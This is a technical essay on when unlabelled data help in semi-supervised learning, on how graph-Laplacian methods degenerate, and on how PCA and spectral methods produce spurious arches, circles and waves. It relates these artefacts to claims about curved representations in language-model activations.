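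For example, setting γ equal to μ halves the variance and doubles the bias. If the inputs have two dimensions, increasing the bandwidth of the ordinary kernel by a factor of √2 has the same effect and requires no unlabelled data. Neither multiplier depends on n, so the penalty does not change the rate of convergence.

However, a method that halved the error at every sample size would also leave the rate unchanged, so the theorem is compatible with the large gain Belkin and colleagues found with 50 labelled digits. The theorem also treats μ as a constant, so it does not cover the case where the analyst keeps adding unlabelled points to a few labelled ones.

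### Links that do improve the rate

Lafferty and Wasserman could prove faster rates once they stated exactly how the target depends on the density. In one example, the target and the density have the same second derivatives. The main bias of local linear regression comes from the target's second derivatives, so with enough unlabelled data an analyst can estimate this bias from the density and subtract it. With n labels, the error then shrinks in proportion to n^(−8/(8+D)). For 10,000 labels and D = 20, this factor is 0.072, compared with 0.215 without the correction. Exact equality is artificial, and Lafferty and Wasserman suggest replacing it with a formula that has a few unknown parameters.

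Another example makes the cluster assumption precise. The analyst uses unlabelled data to find separate dense regions and predicts the average label in each. The error in a region is at most of the order of

1/(nπ) + δ²ξ²

where π is the share of inputs in the region, δ is the target's steepest slope there, and ξ is the region's diameter. If the target is constant in a region that holds a tenth of the inputs, the second term is zero and 10,000 labels give an error of about 0.001, in any number of dimensions. If the target varies within the region, the second term remains however many labels the analyst collects.

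A more cautious method uses the link only to choose the bandwidth. The gain is smaller, but the method keeps the ordinary rate even if the assumed link is wrong.

Lafferty and Wasserman acknowledged that semi-supervised methods had often worked well in practice, but thought their results suggested that "the standard explanations for this success are not correct".

### Curves that labelled points cannot trace

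In *Manifold Regularization and Semi-supervised Learning*, Niyogi (2013) responded with a class of problems in which unlabelled data are essential. The inputs lie on a closed curve, and the label is 1 on one half of the curve and −1 on the other. An analyst who knows the curve needs to find only the two points where the label changes, and can guarantee an error that shrinks at least as fast as √(log n / n).

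The task can be impossible without knowing the curve. Niyogi's construction has a large loop, with an upper and a lower half, and a row of 2n short segments. Thin links join each segment to one half of the loop, and the segment has the same label as that half. Only the links change between versions of the problem, while the loop and the segments stay in place.

With n labelled points, an analyst sees labels on at most n segments. Each of the others could have either label, and the labels on neighbouring segments don't help predict which. Averaged over the possible versions, any method that uses only labelled data will therefore be wrong on half of these segments. Unlabelled points solve the problem by tracing the links between segments.

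This does not contradict Lafferty and Wasserman's theorem. They fix the manifold and let the number of labels grow, so the labelled points eventually become dense enough to follow it, whereas Niyogi allows more intricate curves as the number of labels grows.

Niyogi also proved a version in which the curves cannot bend too sharply. For any number N, there is a class of problems for which a method without unlabelled data needs at least N labels to guarantee an error below 1/100, while a method with unlimited unlabelled data can still learn at the fast rate. The advantage disappears when the number of labels is much larger than N, but N can be astronomically large, so Niyogi argued that the eventual rate matters little in practice. This is a strong objection to relying on rates alone, but the theorem concerns the hardest problems in a class built to be hard, so it does not show how often real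 data pose such problems.

### Gaps that only unlabelled points can resolve

Singh, Nowak and Zhu (2008), in *Finite sample analysis of semi-supervised learning*, reconciled the two results by comparing the gap between clusters with the spacing between data points. If n points are spread over a d-dimensional unit cube, neighbouring points are about n^(−1/d) apart. In a unit square, 100 labelled points are about 0.1 apart, and a million unlabelled points are about 0.001 apart. The labelled points are enough to detect a gap of 0.3 between two clusters. Detecting a gap of 0.01 requires the unlabelled points, and a gap of 0.0001 is too small to detect with either set.

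In their model, the target is smooth within each cluster but can jump at the cluster's edge. A method that uses only labelled data can locate the jump no more precisely than the spacing between labelled points, so it makes mistakes in a strip of about that width. If clusters overlap, the density also jumps at the edge of the overlap, and a method can detect that jump from unlabelled data.

The table gives the resulting errors for 10,000 labels in four dimensions and a target with two derivatives, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

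| Clusters | Labels only | With unlabelled data |
|---|---|---|
| Gap wider than the labelled spacing | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Gap between the labelled and unlabelled spacings | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Gap or overlap narrower than the unlabelled spacing | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Overlap wider than the unlabelled spacing | 0.1 | 0.01 |

Lafferty and Wasserman's negative result resembles the case where the gap between clusters is wide, and Niyogi's positive result resembles the case where only unlabelled data can resolve the gap. When clusters overlap, unlabelled data improve the convergence rate even if the problem stays fixed as the number of labels grows.

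These guarantees require far more unlabelled data than anyone has. The number of unlabelled points must be much larger than n^(2d), which is 10³² in the table's example. This condition is sufficient for the proof, but much less data may be enough in practice. The comparison of spacings is probably the more useful part of the analysis.

### What a graph prior can achieve

None of these positive results is about the Gaussian graph prior itself. Sanz-Alonso and Yang (2020), in *Unlabeled Data Help in Graph-Based Semi-Supervised Learning*, analysed a version with covariance (I + L)^(−s), keeping only the components that vary most slowly over the graph. A larger s favours smoother functions. They proved that, with enough unlabelled data, the posterior concentrates around the true function at the rate

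n^(−β/(2β+m))

up to a logarithmic factor, where β is roughly the number of derivatives of the target and m is the dimension of the manifold. No method can guarantee a faster rate for targets of this smoothness.

For β = 2, squaring this rate gives n^(−4/(4+m)), the same rate that Lafferty and Wasserman derived for ordinary regression on a manifold. The theorem therefore shows that a graph prior can be nearly optimal with the help of unlabelled data, but not that it does better than a good method that uses labels alone.

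The conditions are also demanding. The analyst must know β and m in advance, and the inputs must be spread evenly over a highly symmetric manifold, such as a sphere. For a two-dimensional manifold, the proof requires at least n⁶ unlabelled points, or 10¹² for 100 labels. Sanz-Alonso and Yang say this may be more than necessary, but their informal argument still suggests about n², or 10,000 points. In two dimensions, the theorem also requires s > 2.5, whereas the standard smoothness energy corresponds roughly to s = 1.

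### Checking the link

A link between the shape of the data and the labels can be loosely true and still mislead. Ben-David and colleagues consider two bell-shaped groups of points on a line, each with its own label. If both have a standard deviation of 1 and their centres are 2 apart, the combined density has a single peak halfway between them. The best boundary runs through this peak, but a method that places boundaries in sparse regions would avoid it. If the centres are 4 apart and one group is twice as wide as the other, the density has a dip between them, but the best boundary is elsewhere. Placing the boundary at the dip increases the error by about a quarter.

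Labelled data can help the analyst decide how much to rely on a link between the shape of the data and the labels. Azizyan, Singh and Wasserman (2013), in *Density-Sensitive Semisupervised Inference*, measure the distance between two points along the shortest weighted path, where each unit of length is weighted by exp(−αp) and p is a smoothed version of the local density. With α = 0 this is ordinary distance, and a larger α brings points closer together if a dense path connects them. The analyst chooses α by testing predictions on held-out labels, and can use α = 0 if the link does not hold.

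In tests on 400 simulated points from a rolled-up sheet, with between 5 and 320 labels, a larger α could reduce the error when labels were few. As the number of labels grew, the benefit shrank, and using the density sometimes increased the error.

This check is weakest when labels are scarce, which is when unlabelled data would be most valuable. Choosing α adds an error of the order of log n / n, where n is the number of held-out labels. That is about 0.007 for 1,000 labels but 0.23 for 10. Mey and Loog consider the assumptions the biggest bottleneck in semi-supervised learning, because analysts usually cannot verify them.

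Collecting more unlabelled data does not solve this. Two hospitals could have identical collections of scans, with diagnoses that match the clusters in one and are unrelated to them in the other. We could not distinguish the two hospitals from unlabelled scans alone, however many we had. As Niyogi also points out, we can learn the shape of the inputs from unlabelled data, but not whether the target follows that shape.

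### The missing link for features

A researcher who trains a featurizer only on activations is like an analyst who has only unlabelled data. The activations correspond to the inputs, and what the network computes from them corresponds to the labels. The link assumption is then that later layers respond to the structure the featurizer finds.

Suppose an activation consists of three numbers. The months form a ring in the first two, but later layers use only the third. Principal component analysis may then find a real ring, but moving an activation round it would not change the network's output. Such a ring could arise because texts about neighbouring months mention similar weather and holidays, even if the network computes which month follows June in some other way.

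The geometry of the activations therefore does not by itself show that the network uses it. Conversely, a direction with very little variance may have a large effect on the output, and a method that looks for prominent shapes could miss it.

Interpretability researchers do have an advantage over the hospital, because they can test the link directly by changing activations and observing the network's output.

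## How the Laplacian penalty fails as unlabelled data grow

Even when labels follow the clusters in the data, the Laplacian penalty can give useless predictions, and adding unlabelled points can make them worse. In *Semi-Supervised Learning with the Graph Laplacian*, Nadler, Srebro and Zhou (2009) showed that in two or more dimensions, as the number of unlabelled points grows without limit and the number of labels stays fixed, the scores approach a constant, with a narrow spike at each labelled point where the score has to match the label. This happens even though the analyst ends up knowing the density of the inputs exactly, which should be the ideal case for semi-supervised learning.

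### Why spikes cost almost nothing

As the data grow and the graph's bandwidth σ shrinks slowly enough, the smoothness energy approaches a multiple of J(f) = ∫p²|∇f|², where p is the density. The proof constructs functions that match every label and make J arbitrarily small, but are constant over almost all of the space.

Suppose there are two labelled points at distance 1 from each other. The one at the origin has label 0 and the other has label 1. For a small radius ε, consider the function

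f(x) = min(‖x‖/ε, 1)

It is 0 at the origin, rises in a straight line to 1 at distance ε, and stays at 1 everywhere else, so it matches both labels. Its slope is 1/ε inside a ball of radius ε and zero outside. The ball has volume V_d ε^d, where V_d is the volume of a ball of radius 1. If the density is at most p_max, then

J(f) ≤ p_max² · (1/ε²) · V_d ε^d = p_max² V_d ε^(d−2)

In three dimensions, V_d is 4.19 and the bound is 4.19 p_max² ε. Reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.01 makes the squared slope 100 times larger but the ball's volume 1,000 times smaller, so the bound falls by a factor of ten. As ε approaches zero, so does the energy, and the function becomes 1 everywhere except at the origin. Even an unlabelled point very close to the point labelled 0 then gets a score of 1.

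The table gives the energy of this function when the density is constant, in units of p².

| Radius ε | One dimension | Two dimensions | Three dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3.14 | 4.19 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 3.14 | 0.419 |
| 0.01 | 200 | 3.14 | 0.0419 |

In two dimensions, the smaller ball exactly offsets the steeper slope, so Nadler and colleagues use a function that rises with the logarithm of the distance. Its energy also approaches zero, but so slowly that halving the bound requires roughly squaring ε.

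The theorem is about the integral J. In *Analysis of p-Laplacian Regularization in Semi-Supervised Learning*, Slepčev and Thorpe (2017) later proved that the minimisers on the graphs themselves degenerate in this way.

Allowing for errors in the labels doesn't help, because the spiked functions fit the labels exactly, so both terms of the objective still vanish. The ambient term in manifold regularization prevents spikes, but Nadler and colleagues thought it unclear how the resulting solution depends on the density.

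### Why one dimension is safe

On a line, a function that goes from 0 at one labelled point to 1 at the other has to make the whole change between them. If the points are a distance 1 apart and the density p is constant, the lowest possible energy is p², which a linear function achieves. Making the change steeper increases the energy, as the table shows.

This depends on shrinking the bandwidth as the data grow. With a fixed bandwidth, giving every unlabelled point the same score leaves almost no penalty, even on a line, because pairs that include a labelled point become a negligible share of all pairs. Nadler and colleagues demonstrated this with two one-dimensional clusters, a label at the centre of each, and a bandwidth of 0.4. The solution was reasonable with 50 points but became flatter, with sharper spikes, at 500 and 3,500.

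### How many labels are enough

By a rough calculation, spikes have lower energy than a smooth solution when the fraction of points with labels, l/n, is well below σ². Ignoring constants, each of the n points has about nσ^d neighbours. If all unlabelled points have the same score, only the edges at the l labelled points contribute to the energy, so the total is about l·nσ^d. A function that changes smoothly across the data has energy of about n²σ^(d+2).

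Calder, Slepčev and Thorpe proved in *Rates of Convergence for Laplacian Semi-Supervised Learning with Low Labeling Rates* (2020) that this is the right threshold. With a bandwidth of σ = 0.1, it is about one label per hundred points. A smaller bandwidth lowers the threshold, but too small a bandwidth disconnects the graph. For n points in three dimensions, the smallest usable bandwidth is roughly (log n / n)^(1/3). If the rule holds down to that bandwidth, as they expect, a million points need about 580 labels and a billion need about 7,500.

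An analyst who collects more unlabelled data may therefore need more labels to keep the method working. The extra points improve the estimate of the density, and so of J, but J is the wrong quantity to minimise. Estimating it more accurately brings the scores closer to its uninformative minimum.

Lafferty and Wasserman did not encounter this problem because they held the labelled fraction constant. Nadler and colleagues found that setting unsatisfactory because the user must choose the "just right" number of unlabelled points without guidance.

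### Random walks that rarely meet a label

Treating the scores as random-walk probabilities also explains the failure. As the points become denser and the steps shorter, the time a walker takes to move from one cluster to another approaches a finite value. But the time it takes to reach a particular labelled point grows without limit, because a single point becomes an ever smaller target. The walker therefore visits both clusters many times before it reaches any label, so its starting point no longer affects which label it reaches first.

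This can happen in graphs of moderate size. Von Luxburg, Radl and Hein proved in *Hitting and commute times in large graphs are often misleading* (2010) that in large, well-connected graphs, the expected time to reach a node depends almost entirely on the total weight of that node's edges. In their simulations, about 1,000 points were often enough, and the effect was stronger in higher dimensions. Edge weight predicts the expected time less accurately if the graph has a narrow bottleneck, so the problem may take more data to appear when clusters have very few edges between them.

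The scores approach a constant equal to the average of the labels, weighted by the total edge weight at each labelled point. For example, if a point with label 0 has total edge weight 30 and a point with label 1 has total edge weight 10, nearly every score will be close to 0.25. A threshold of 0.5 then assigns almost all the data to class 0, only because its labelled point is in a denser region.

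### A better result from an unfinished calculation

Nadler and colleagues tested the method on 3,000 points in a plane, drawn from two round Gaussian clusters with standard deviation 1 and centres 4 apart. The clusters were the two classes, −1 and 1, and two points in each were labelled. The problem is easy, since a straight line halfway between the centres would misclassify only about 2.3 per cent of points.

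They first solved the averaging equations directly. The scores were almost constant, and a threshold of zero misclassified 45 per cent of the points, close to random guessing. They then used label propagation, starting every unlabelled point at zero and stopping after 1,000 rounds, and the error was 17.1 per cent. These scores satisfied the equations to within about 0.0002 but had not converged.

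The better figure therefore came from stopping the iteration before it had solved the stated problem. After 1,000 rounds, a point's score reflects only walkers that reach a label within 1,000 steps, and all others count as zero. Walkers that arrive early are more likely to have started in the same cluster as the label. Stopping early adds an assumption that the smoothness energy does not contain, and a researcher who reported only the 17.1 per cent could wrongly credit the energy for it.

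The nearly constant scores still classified the points sensibly when the threshold was well chosen. In another test, with 20-dimensional data and one label per class, the squared error approached 1, the error of predicting zero everywhere, as unlabelled points were added. Yet the classification error with the best possible threshold fell slightly. That threshold is hard to find with few labels, especially when the class sizes are unknown, and such flat scores give no meaningful measure of confidence.

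Nadler and colleagues knew of no theoretical explanation for this. In *Poisson Learning*, Calder, Cook and colleagues (2020) traced most of the failure to the constant. They classified 70,000 images of handwritten digits using one labelled image per digit, giving each image a score for each digit and choosing the highest. Accuracy was about 16 per cent, but rose to 85.9 per cent when they subtracted the constant from each digit's scores before choosing.

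Their own method, Poisson learning, subtracts the average label from each label, releases walkers from the labelled points, and records the labels they carry to each node. Late visits then cancel out, so the scores depend on where walkers go before they have spread over the whole graph. This makes explicit the assumption that early stopping had introduced by accident. In *Convergence rates for Poisson learning to a Poisson equation with measure data*, Bungert, Calder and colleagues (2024) proved that the method has a meaningful limit even with a fixed number of labels. But the limiting scores are infinite at the labelled points, so they are better suited to choosing a class than to predicting a number.

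### Making spikes expensive

Other repairs change the penalty. The p-Laplacian replaces the squared difference between neighbours with |fᵢ − fⱼ|^p. In the proof above, the squared slope 1/ε² becomes 1/ε^p, and the energy of a spike is proportional to ε^(d−p). If p is greater than d, narrower spikes have higher energy. El Alaoui, Cheng and colleagues (2016) therefore recommended p = d + 1 in *Asymptotic behavior of ℓ_p-based Laplacian regularization in semi-supervised learning*.

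They did not recommend a larger p, because the density has less influence as p grows. On a line, the slope of the best function is proportional to the density to the power −2/(p − 1). Where the data are ten times sparser, the function is 100 times steeper with p = 2, 4.6 times steeper with p = 4, and 1.26 times steeper with p = 21. Values as large as 21 may be necessary to prevent spikes. Belkin and Niyogi (2002), in *Using Manifold Structure for Partially Labelled Classification*, guessed that describing a handwritten zero takes up to 15 or 20 parameters. With so large a p, the penalty might make almost no use of the clusters.

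How the analyst builds the graph can change this conclusion. Flores Rios, Calder and Lerman (2019), in *Algorithms for ℓ_p-Based Semi-Supervised Learning on Graphs*, proved that on standard nearest-neighbour graphs the density still matters however large p is. They also found that p-Laplacian predictions on images improved with more unlabelled data. But the p-Laplacian equations are nonlinear, so they take longer to solve.

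Choosing p > d is not enough either. Slepčev and Thorpe proved that spikes return unless the bandwidth shrinks faster than n^(−1/p). Ignoring constants, a million points in three dimensions with p = 4 require a bandwidth below 0.032 to prevent spikes and above 0.024 to keep the graph connected. They removed the upper limit by changing how the method imposes the labels.

Another approach keeps the squared differences but increases the edge weights near labels. An early version multiplied the weights of edges touching a labelled point by the ratio of unlabelled to labelled points. Calder and Slepčev (2018), in *Properly-Weighted Graph Laplacian for Semi-Supervised Learning*, proved that this still fails in the limit, because the region with larger weights shrinks as the data grow. They instead multiply weights by r^(−α) throughout a neighbourhood of each label, where r is the distance to the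 label. The energy of a spike is then proportional to ε^(d−2−α), so α must exceed d − 2.

This method is still linear and fast, but the analyst must know the dimension of the data at least roughly. The penalty also no longer encodes only a belief about the scores, because it now depends on which points have labels. Labelling one more point changes which functions count as smooth.

*Poisson Learning* compared several methods on the digit images. The table shows average accuracy in per cent over 100 random choices of labels.

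| Method | One label per digit | Five labels per digit |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Laplacian | 16.1 | 69.5 |
| Nearest label along the graph | 55.8 | 74.1 |
| Larger weights on edges at labels | 55.8 | 94.6 |
| p-Laplacian | 72.3 | 91.9 |
| Poisson learning | 90.2 | 95.3 |

The early reweighting method did well with five labels per digit, even though it fails in the limit of infinite unlabelled data. In Calder and Slepčev's own tests on digits, their version performed about as well as the early method, so its theoretical advantage made little difference there.

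### Why the eigenvector method works

Belkin and Niyogi's method, which predates the harmonic solution, avoids spikes by restricting the functions it can fit. An eigenvector of L is a vector e for which Le = λe, where the number λ is its eigenvalue. If e has length one, its smoothness energy is λ, so eigenvectors with small eigenvalues vary slowly over the graph. The analyst computes the few with the smallest eigenvalues and finds the combination that best fits the labels. A narrow spike would need many eigenvectors, so a few cannot produce one.

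This method did nearly as well on 60,000 images of digits with 100 labels and 20 eigenvectors as a nearest-neighbour classifier did with 5,000 labels. Belkin and Niyogi explained that the images lie near a manifold and the eigenvectors approximate a natural basis for functions on it.

Nadler and colleagues instead attributed the method's success to regions of low density that separate the classes. If the data form well-separated clusters, the first eigenvectors are nearly constant within each cluster. Combining them can give each cluster its own label, whether or not the data lie on a low-dimensional manifold.

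They supported this with 3,000 points spread evenly through a box with sides of 1, 0.8 and 0.6. The box has a simple geometry but no clusters. They tried three targets, each of which divided the box with a flat boundary:

- whether a point is in the right half of the longest side
- whether it is further along the longest side than the middle one, relative to their lengths
- whether it is further along the middle side than the shortest one, relative to their lengths

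The error differed markedly between the targets, even when the researchers used the test data to choose the number of eigenvectors. The eigenvectors of a box are products of cosine waves along its sides, and waves along longer sides come first. With 20 labels, Belkin and Niyogi's rule of one eigenvector for every five labels gives four. In the limit of many points, none of these four varies along the shortest side. The method then cannot use that coordinate, and its error on the third target is at least 25 per cent.

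The eigenvector method can therefore learn only targets that resemble its slowest-varying patterns. Using more eigenvectors widens the range of targets but requires more labels. Zhou and Srebro (2011) found in *Error Analysis of Laplacian Eigenmaps for Semi-supervised Learning* that the best number of eigenvectors depends on the dimension of the data, which the analyst usually doesn't know.

The box shows that a simple geometry is not enough for the method to succeed, but it does not prove that clusters explain the result on digits. In an artificial example from Belkin and Niyogi, each class was one part of a closed curve, and the eigenvectors helped because they followed the curve. Digit images may have both clusters and a manifold structure, so either could explain the high accuracy. That accuracy is good evidence that the method's slow patterns suit the digit labels, but it does not confirm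 the reason Belkin and Niyogi gave for using those patterns.

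## Curves and waves that smoothness produces by itself

In Nadler and colleagues' box experiment, the slowest eigenvectors were cosine waves, although the points filled the box evenly, with no wave pattern. Spectral methods, which describe data through the eigenvectors of a graph Laplacian or a similarity matrix, generally produce these waves when similarity falls off smoothly with distance. Plotting the waves against one another gives arches, circles and rippling curves. Geneticists once read these patterns as traces of ancient migrations, and interpretability researchers now find similar shapes in the activations of language models.

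### Why a chain plots as an arch

Suppose n points form a chain, with an edge of weight one between neighbours. At every point except the two ends, multiplying a vector v by the Laplacian gives

(Lv)ⱼ = 2vⱼ − vⱼ₋₁ − vⱼ₊₁

If vⱼ is the wave cos(θ(j − ½)), the right-hand side equals (2 − 2 cos θ)vⱼ, because cos(a − θ) + cos(a + θ) = 2 cos θ cos a. The wave therefore satisfies the eigenvector equation at every interior point for any θ.

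The ends determine which values of θ are possible. Point 1 has one neighbour, so its equation contains only v₁ − v₂. This matches the interior formula if we imagine an extra point 0 with v₀ = v₁, and the cosine has this property because it is symmetric about j = ½. At the other end, the condition is vₙ₊₁ = vₙ, which holds when θ is a multiple of π/n. The eigenvectors are therefore

vⱼ = cos(πk(j − ½)/n), with eigenvalue 2 − 2 cos(πk/n)

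for k = 0, 1, …, n − 1. The case k = 0 is the constant vector. For a chain of five points, the next three are:

| | Point 1 | Point 2 | Point 3 | Point 4 | Point 5 | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 0.951 | 0.588 | 0 | −0.588 | −0.951 | 0.382 |
| k = 2 | 0.809 | −0.309 | −1 | −0.309 | 0.809 | 1.382 |
| k = 3 | 0.588 | −0.951 | 0 | 0.951 | −0.588 | 2.618 |

The k = 1 vector falls steadily from one end to the other, so it gives the order of the points. The k = 2 vector is high at both ends and low in the middle. Since cos 2a = 2cos²a − 1, each k = 2 entry is twice the square of the corresponding k = 1 entry, minus one, so plotting the two vectors against each other puts the points on a parabola.

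The chain's only structure is its order, and the k = 1 vector determines the others. But an analyst who saw only the plot might conclude that the data vary in two ways and call the second "extremeness".

A ring has no ends, so both sines and cosines satisfy the equation, in pairs with equal eigenvalues. Using the slowest-varying pair as coordinates places the points on a circle. If an analyst builds a graph that joins each month to the next and December to January, its slowest-varying pair of eigenvectors places the months on a perfect circle without using any activations.

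### The same waves in principal component analysis

Principal component analysis (PCA) uses the inner products between data points instead of a graph. Suppose the inner product of two points depends only on how far apart they are in some order, and shrinks as that distance grows. Multiplying a wave by the matrix of inner products replaces each value with a weighted sum of nearby values. Neighbouring values of a slow wave are similar and add up, while those of a fast wave largely cancel. The slow waves therefore account for the most variance and become the first components.

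*Interpreting principal components analyses of spatial population genetic variation* (Novembre and Stephens, 2008) lists the standard cases. Evenly spaced items on a line give approximate sine and cosine waves, items on a circle give exact ones, and a grid gives waves in two dimensions. *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems* (Park, 2024) similarly relates principal components to Fourier transforms for physical systems on a lattice.

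A graph method can impose a curve on straight data, but PCA cannot, because it only rotates the data and drops the directions with little variance. Five evenly spaced points on a line have a single principal component and no arch. Joining each of these points to its neighbours gives the chain above, whose eigenvectors form an arch.

A curve in a PCA plot, by contrast, is a property of the data. If distant items have inner products near zero, they are nearly orthogonal, so the curve through them has to keep turning into new dimensions. An analyst using PCA may mistake each of these dimensions for a separate finding.

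### Votes, genes and neurons

Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008), in *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*, studied votes in the 2005 US House of Representatives. They selected the 401 members who voted on at least 90 per cent of 669 roll calls. The distance d between two members was roughly the share of roll calls on which they disagreed. The researchers trusted small distances more than large ones, so they converted each distance to 1 − e^(−d), which levels off as d grows. They applied multidimensional scaling, which places items in a few dimensions while preserving the distances between them as well as possible. The members formed two horseshoes, one for each party.

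The levelling off helps explain the bend. Suppose three members have positions 0, 0.5 and 1 on a line. The converted distance is 0.39 for each half and 0.63 for the whole. If the line stayed straight, the two halves would add up to 0.79, so the method has to bend the line to bring its ends closer together.

Diaconis and colleagues showed that a single left–right order within a party is enough to produce a horseshoe. In their model, members sit at even intervals on a line, and each bill splits the line at a random point. If x is a member's position between 0 and 1, the first two eigenvectors are approximately sin(3.67(x − ½)) and cos(6.39(x − ½)). When they added a second party at a fixed distance from the first, the leading eigenvector separated the parties. The next two eigenvectors described the order within each party and had equal eigenvalues. The real votes roughly fit this pattern,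 with eigenvalues of 0.132, 0.0076 and 0.0063.

These horseshoes are only approximately parabolic. The sine peaks at x = 0.93 and then turns back slightly, so the most extreme members lie a little inside the tips. Ranking them by the horizontal coordinate alone would put some in the wrong order.

The order along the horseshoes mostly agreed with ratings by the campaign group Americans for Democratic Action. One exception was a pair of Republicans who were 125 places apart, although the group rated both 15 per cent liberal. Each had taken the liberal side on three of the group's 20 chosen votes, but never on the same one. The order therefore contains real information about voting, although the bend is not evidence of a second political dimension.

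Cavalli-Sforza and colleagues used PCA to map human genetic variation across continents, and interpreted gradients and waves in the maps as signatures of specific migrations. Novembre and Stephens re-examined this interpretation by simulating populations on a 31 × 31 grid that exchanged migrants at a constant, uniform rate, without any great expansion. In all ten independent runs, the first component was a gradient across the map and the second was a gradient at right angles to it. The third was typically a saddle and the fourth a mound or bowl. The earlier maps contained similar shapes.

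Testing the components for statistical significance did not remove the problem. In a simulation of 50 individuals from a line of 100 populations, 12 components were significant at the 5 per cent level, although the habitat had only one dimension. The test can show that a component is more than noise, as these waves are, but not that it has its own cause.

The researchers also found an arch in real data from greenish warblers, birds that live in a ring around the Tibetan plateau. Where the ends of the ring meet in Siberia, the two populations do not interbreed, so genetically the populations form something more like a line. The first component followed position along this line and the second followed distance from its middle. The plot was an open horseshoe rather than a circle, so its shape did reflect how the populations are connected.

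The migrations may still have happened, but the waves are weak evidence for them. Even a real migration can be misleading on such a map. According to *Simulation of Molecular Data under Diverse Evolutionary Scenarios*, François and colleagues later simulated the spread of farmers across Europe and found that expansions often produce gradients at right angles to the direction of travel. *Correcting Principal Component Maps for Effects of Spatial Autocorrelation* (Frichot, Schoville and colleagues, 2012) combines PCA with an explicit model of local genetic similarity to correct for the waves.

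Shinn's *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (2023) extended the warning to neuroscience. Dyer and Kording explain in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (2023) that Shinn applied PCA to smooth signals and to brief signals shifted in time or space, which are common in recordings of neurons and behaviour. The components oscillated even when the signals did not.

Smoothness produces waves by the argument above, and a short calculation in *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* shows how shifts produce them. Suppose every neuron responds with the same bump z(t), but neuron i has strength aᵢ and a small time shift τᵢ. Its response is then

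aᵢz(t + τᵢ) ≈ aᵢz(t) + aᵢτᵢz′(t)

One component would describe all the neurons if there were no shifts, but the shifts add a second component shaped like z′, which is positive while the bump rises and negative while it falls, much like one cycle of a wave. In recordings from a memory task, the second and third components closely resembled the first and second derivatives of the leading one, so the neurons may have carried one signal with variable timing rather than three signals.

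Dyer and Kording note that very different datasets can have similar components for this reason. Finding the same waves in a second recording is therefore little evidence that the waves have a specific biological meaning. Dyer and Kording also cite evidence that jPCA, a method designed to find rotations in neural activity, can find rotations where none exist.

Plots of how an activation changes from layer to layer need similar caution. In many networks, each layer adds an update to a running vector, so neighbouring layers have similar activations by construction. If the updates were random, the vector would follow a random walk and, as the LessWrong post *the purposeful drunkard* explains, there would be no pattern in the processing to find. Yet PCA turns a random walk in many dimensions into smooth Lissajous curves, the figures made by plotting one wave against another.

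### Circles and ripples in language models

Text has the kind of smooth similarity that produces these shapes. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) found in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* that, after adjusting for each word's overall frequency, how often two month names occur near each other in Wikipedia depends mainly on the interval between the months. They call this translation symmetry.

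They first studied word embedding models such as word2vec, which give each word a vector and learn only from how often pairs of words occur together. Earlier work had shown that these vectors encode the leading eigenvectors of a matrix with entries

Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / (½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ))

where Pᵢⱼ is the probability that words i and j occur together and Pᵢ is the frequency of word i. An entry is positive if the two words occur together more often than chance would predict. Under translation symmetry, the eigenvectors are waves, so the months should form a circle and historical years an open curve. The vectors for US states should vary slowly across the map. Karkada and colleagues found good agreement with these predictions in word embeddings and in the activations of large language models.

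Faster waves explain the ripples that appear when researchers plot more than two dimensions. If the similarity between months falls off exponentially, a wave with n cycles a year has variance roughly proportional to 1/(1 + σ²π²n²), where σ is the interval, in half-years, over which similarity falls by a factor of e. With σ = 1, the two-cycle wave has 27 per cent of the one-cycle wave's variance, and the three-cycle wave has 12 per cent. The frequencies for historical years follow the same equations as those for members of one party in the House, once the constants match.

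The researchers also deleted the co-occurrences between months from the Wikipedia statistics and rebuilt the embeddings with 1,000 dimensions. The months (excluding "May", which is ambiguous) still formed a circle in the right order. Other words carry information about the season. For example, "ski" occurs more often with "December" than with "August". A handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to recover the order, but the unrelated number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not. This is good evidence that the circle comes from seasonal information in the text.

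Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, ask what distance along such a curve means. They define a feature as a set of possible values with a distance between them, such as the dates of a year. They assume that each value corresponds to its own direction in the activations, with nearby values in nearby directions, and that for nearby values the cosine similarity between their directions is a decreasing function g of the squared distance d².

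From these assumptions, they prove that length along the curve is proportional to distance between the feature's values. For two vectors of length one, the squared distance is 2 minus twice their cosine similarity. When the distance d between two feature values is small, the similarity is about 1 + g′(0)d², so the distance between their vectors is about √(−2g′(0)) times d. The same factor therefore converts any small change in the feature's value into length along the curve, however much the curve bends.

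Modell and colleagues tested this on the years 1900 to 1999 in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. They used an SAE to isolate the representation of years, joined each point to its nearest neighbours and measured distance along the resulting graph. The years followed calendar order almost perfectly along the curve, with a rank correlation above 0.99, but recent years were further apart. A logarithmic scale based on the number of years before 2019, when OpenAI released GPT-2, gave a correlation of 0.99. On that scale, the decade from 1989 to 1999 is 4.6 times as long as the decade from 1900 to 1910.

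The order is strong evidence that the representation contains a timeline. The logarithmic scale is more tentative, because the researchers proposed it after the ordinary calendar had failed. The original circular distance gave a correlation of 0.97 for text embeddings of dates, but the fit for colours was weaker. Modell and colleagues warn that a false link in a nearest-neighbour graph can cause enormous errors in distance, and analysts often have to remove such links by hand.

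### What a plot can support

A curved plot can suggest three different claims: that the activations contain a similarity structure, that the curve's extra dimensions are separate concepts, and that the model uses those dimensions.

A PCA plot can support the claim about similarity, especially when the analyst made the plot without using the expected order. The circle of months and the timeline in GPT-2 are good evidence of this kind. A plot of Laplacian eigenvectors is weaker evidence, because it shows a curve even when the points lie on a straight line. Comparing the original distances between activations with the expected order avoids this problem.

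Separate concepts cannbe inferred from the curve's extra dimensions alone, because a single order would already produce a series of waves. A better test is whether a component varies among items at the same position in the order. In the warbler data, the third component had no clear relationship to position along the range and mainly reflected differences among birds in eastern Siberia. It is therefore a better candidate for a separate factor than the second component, although it could also be noise.

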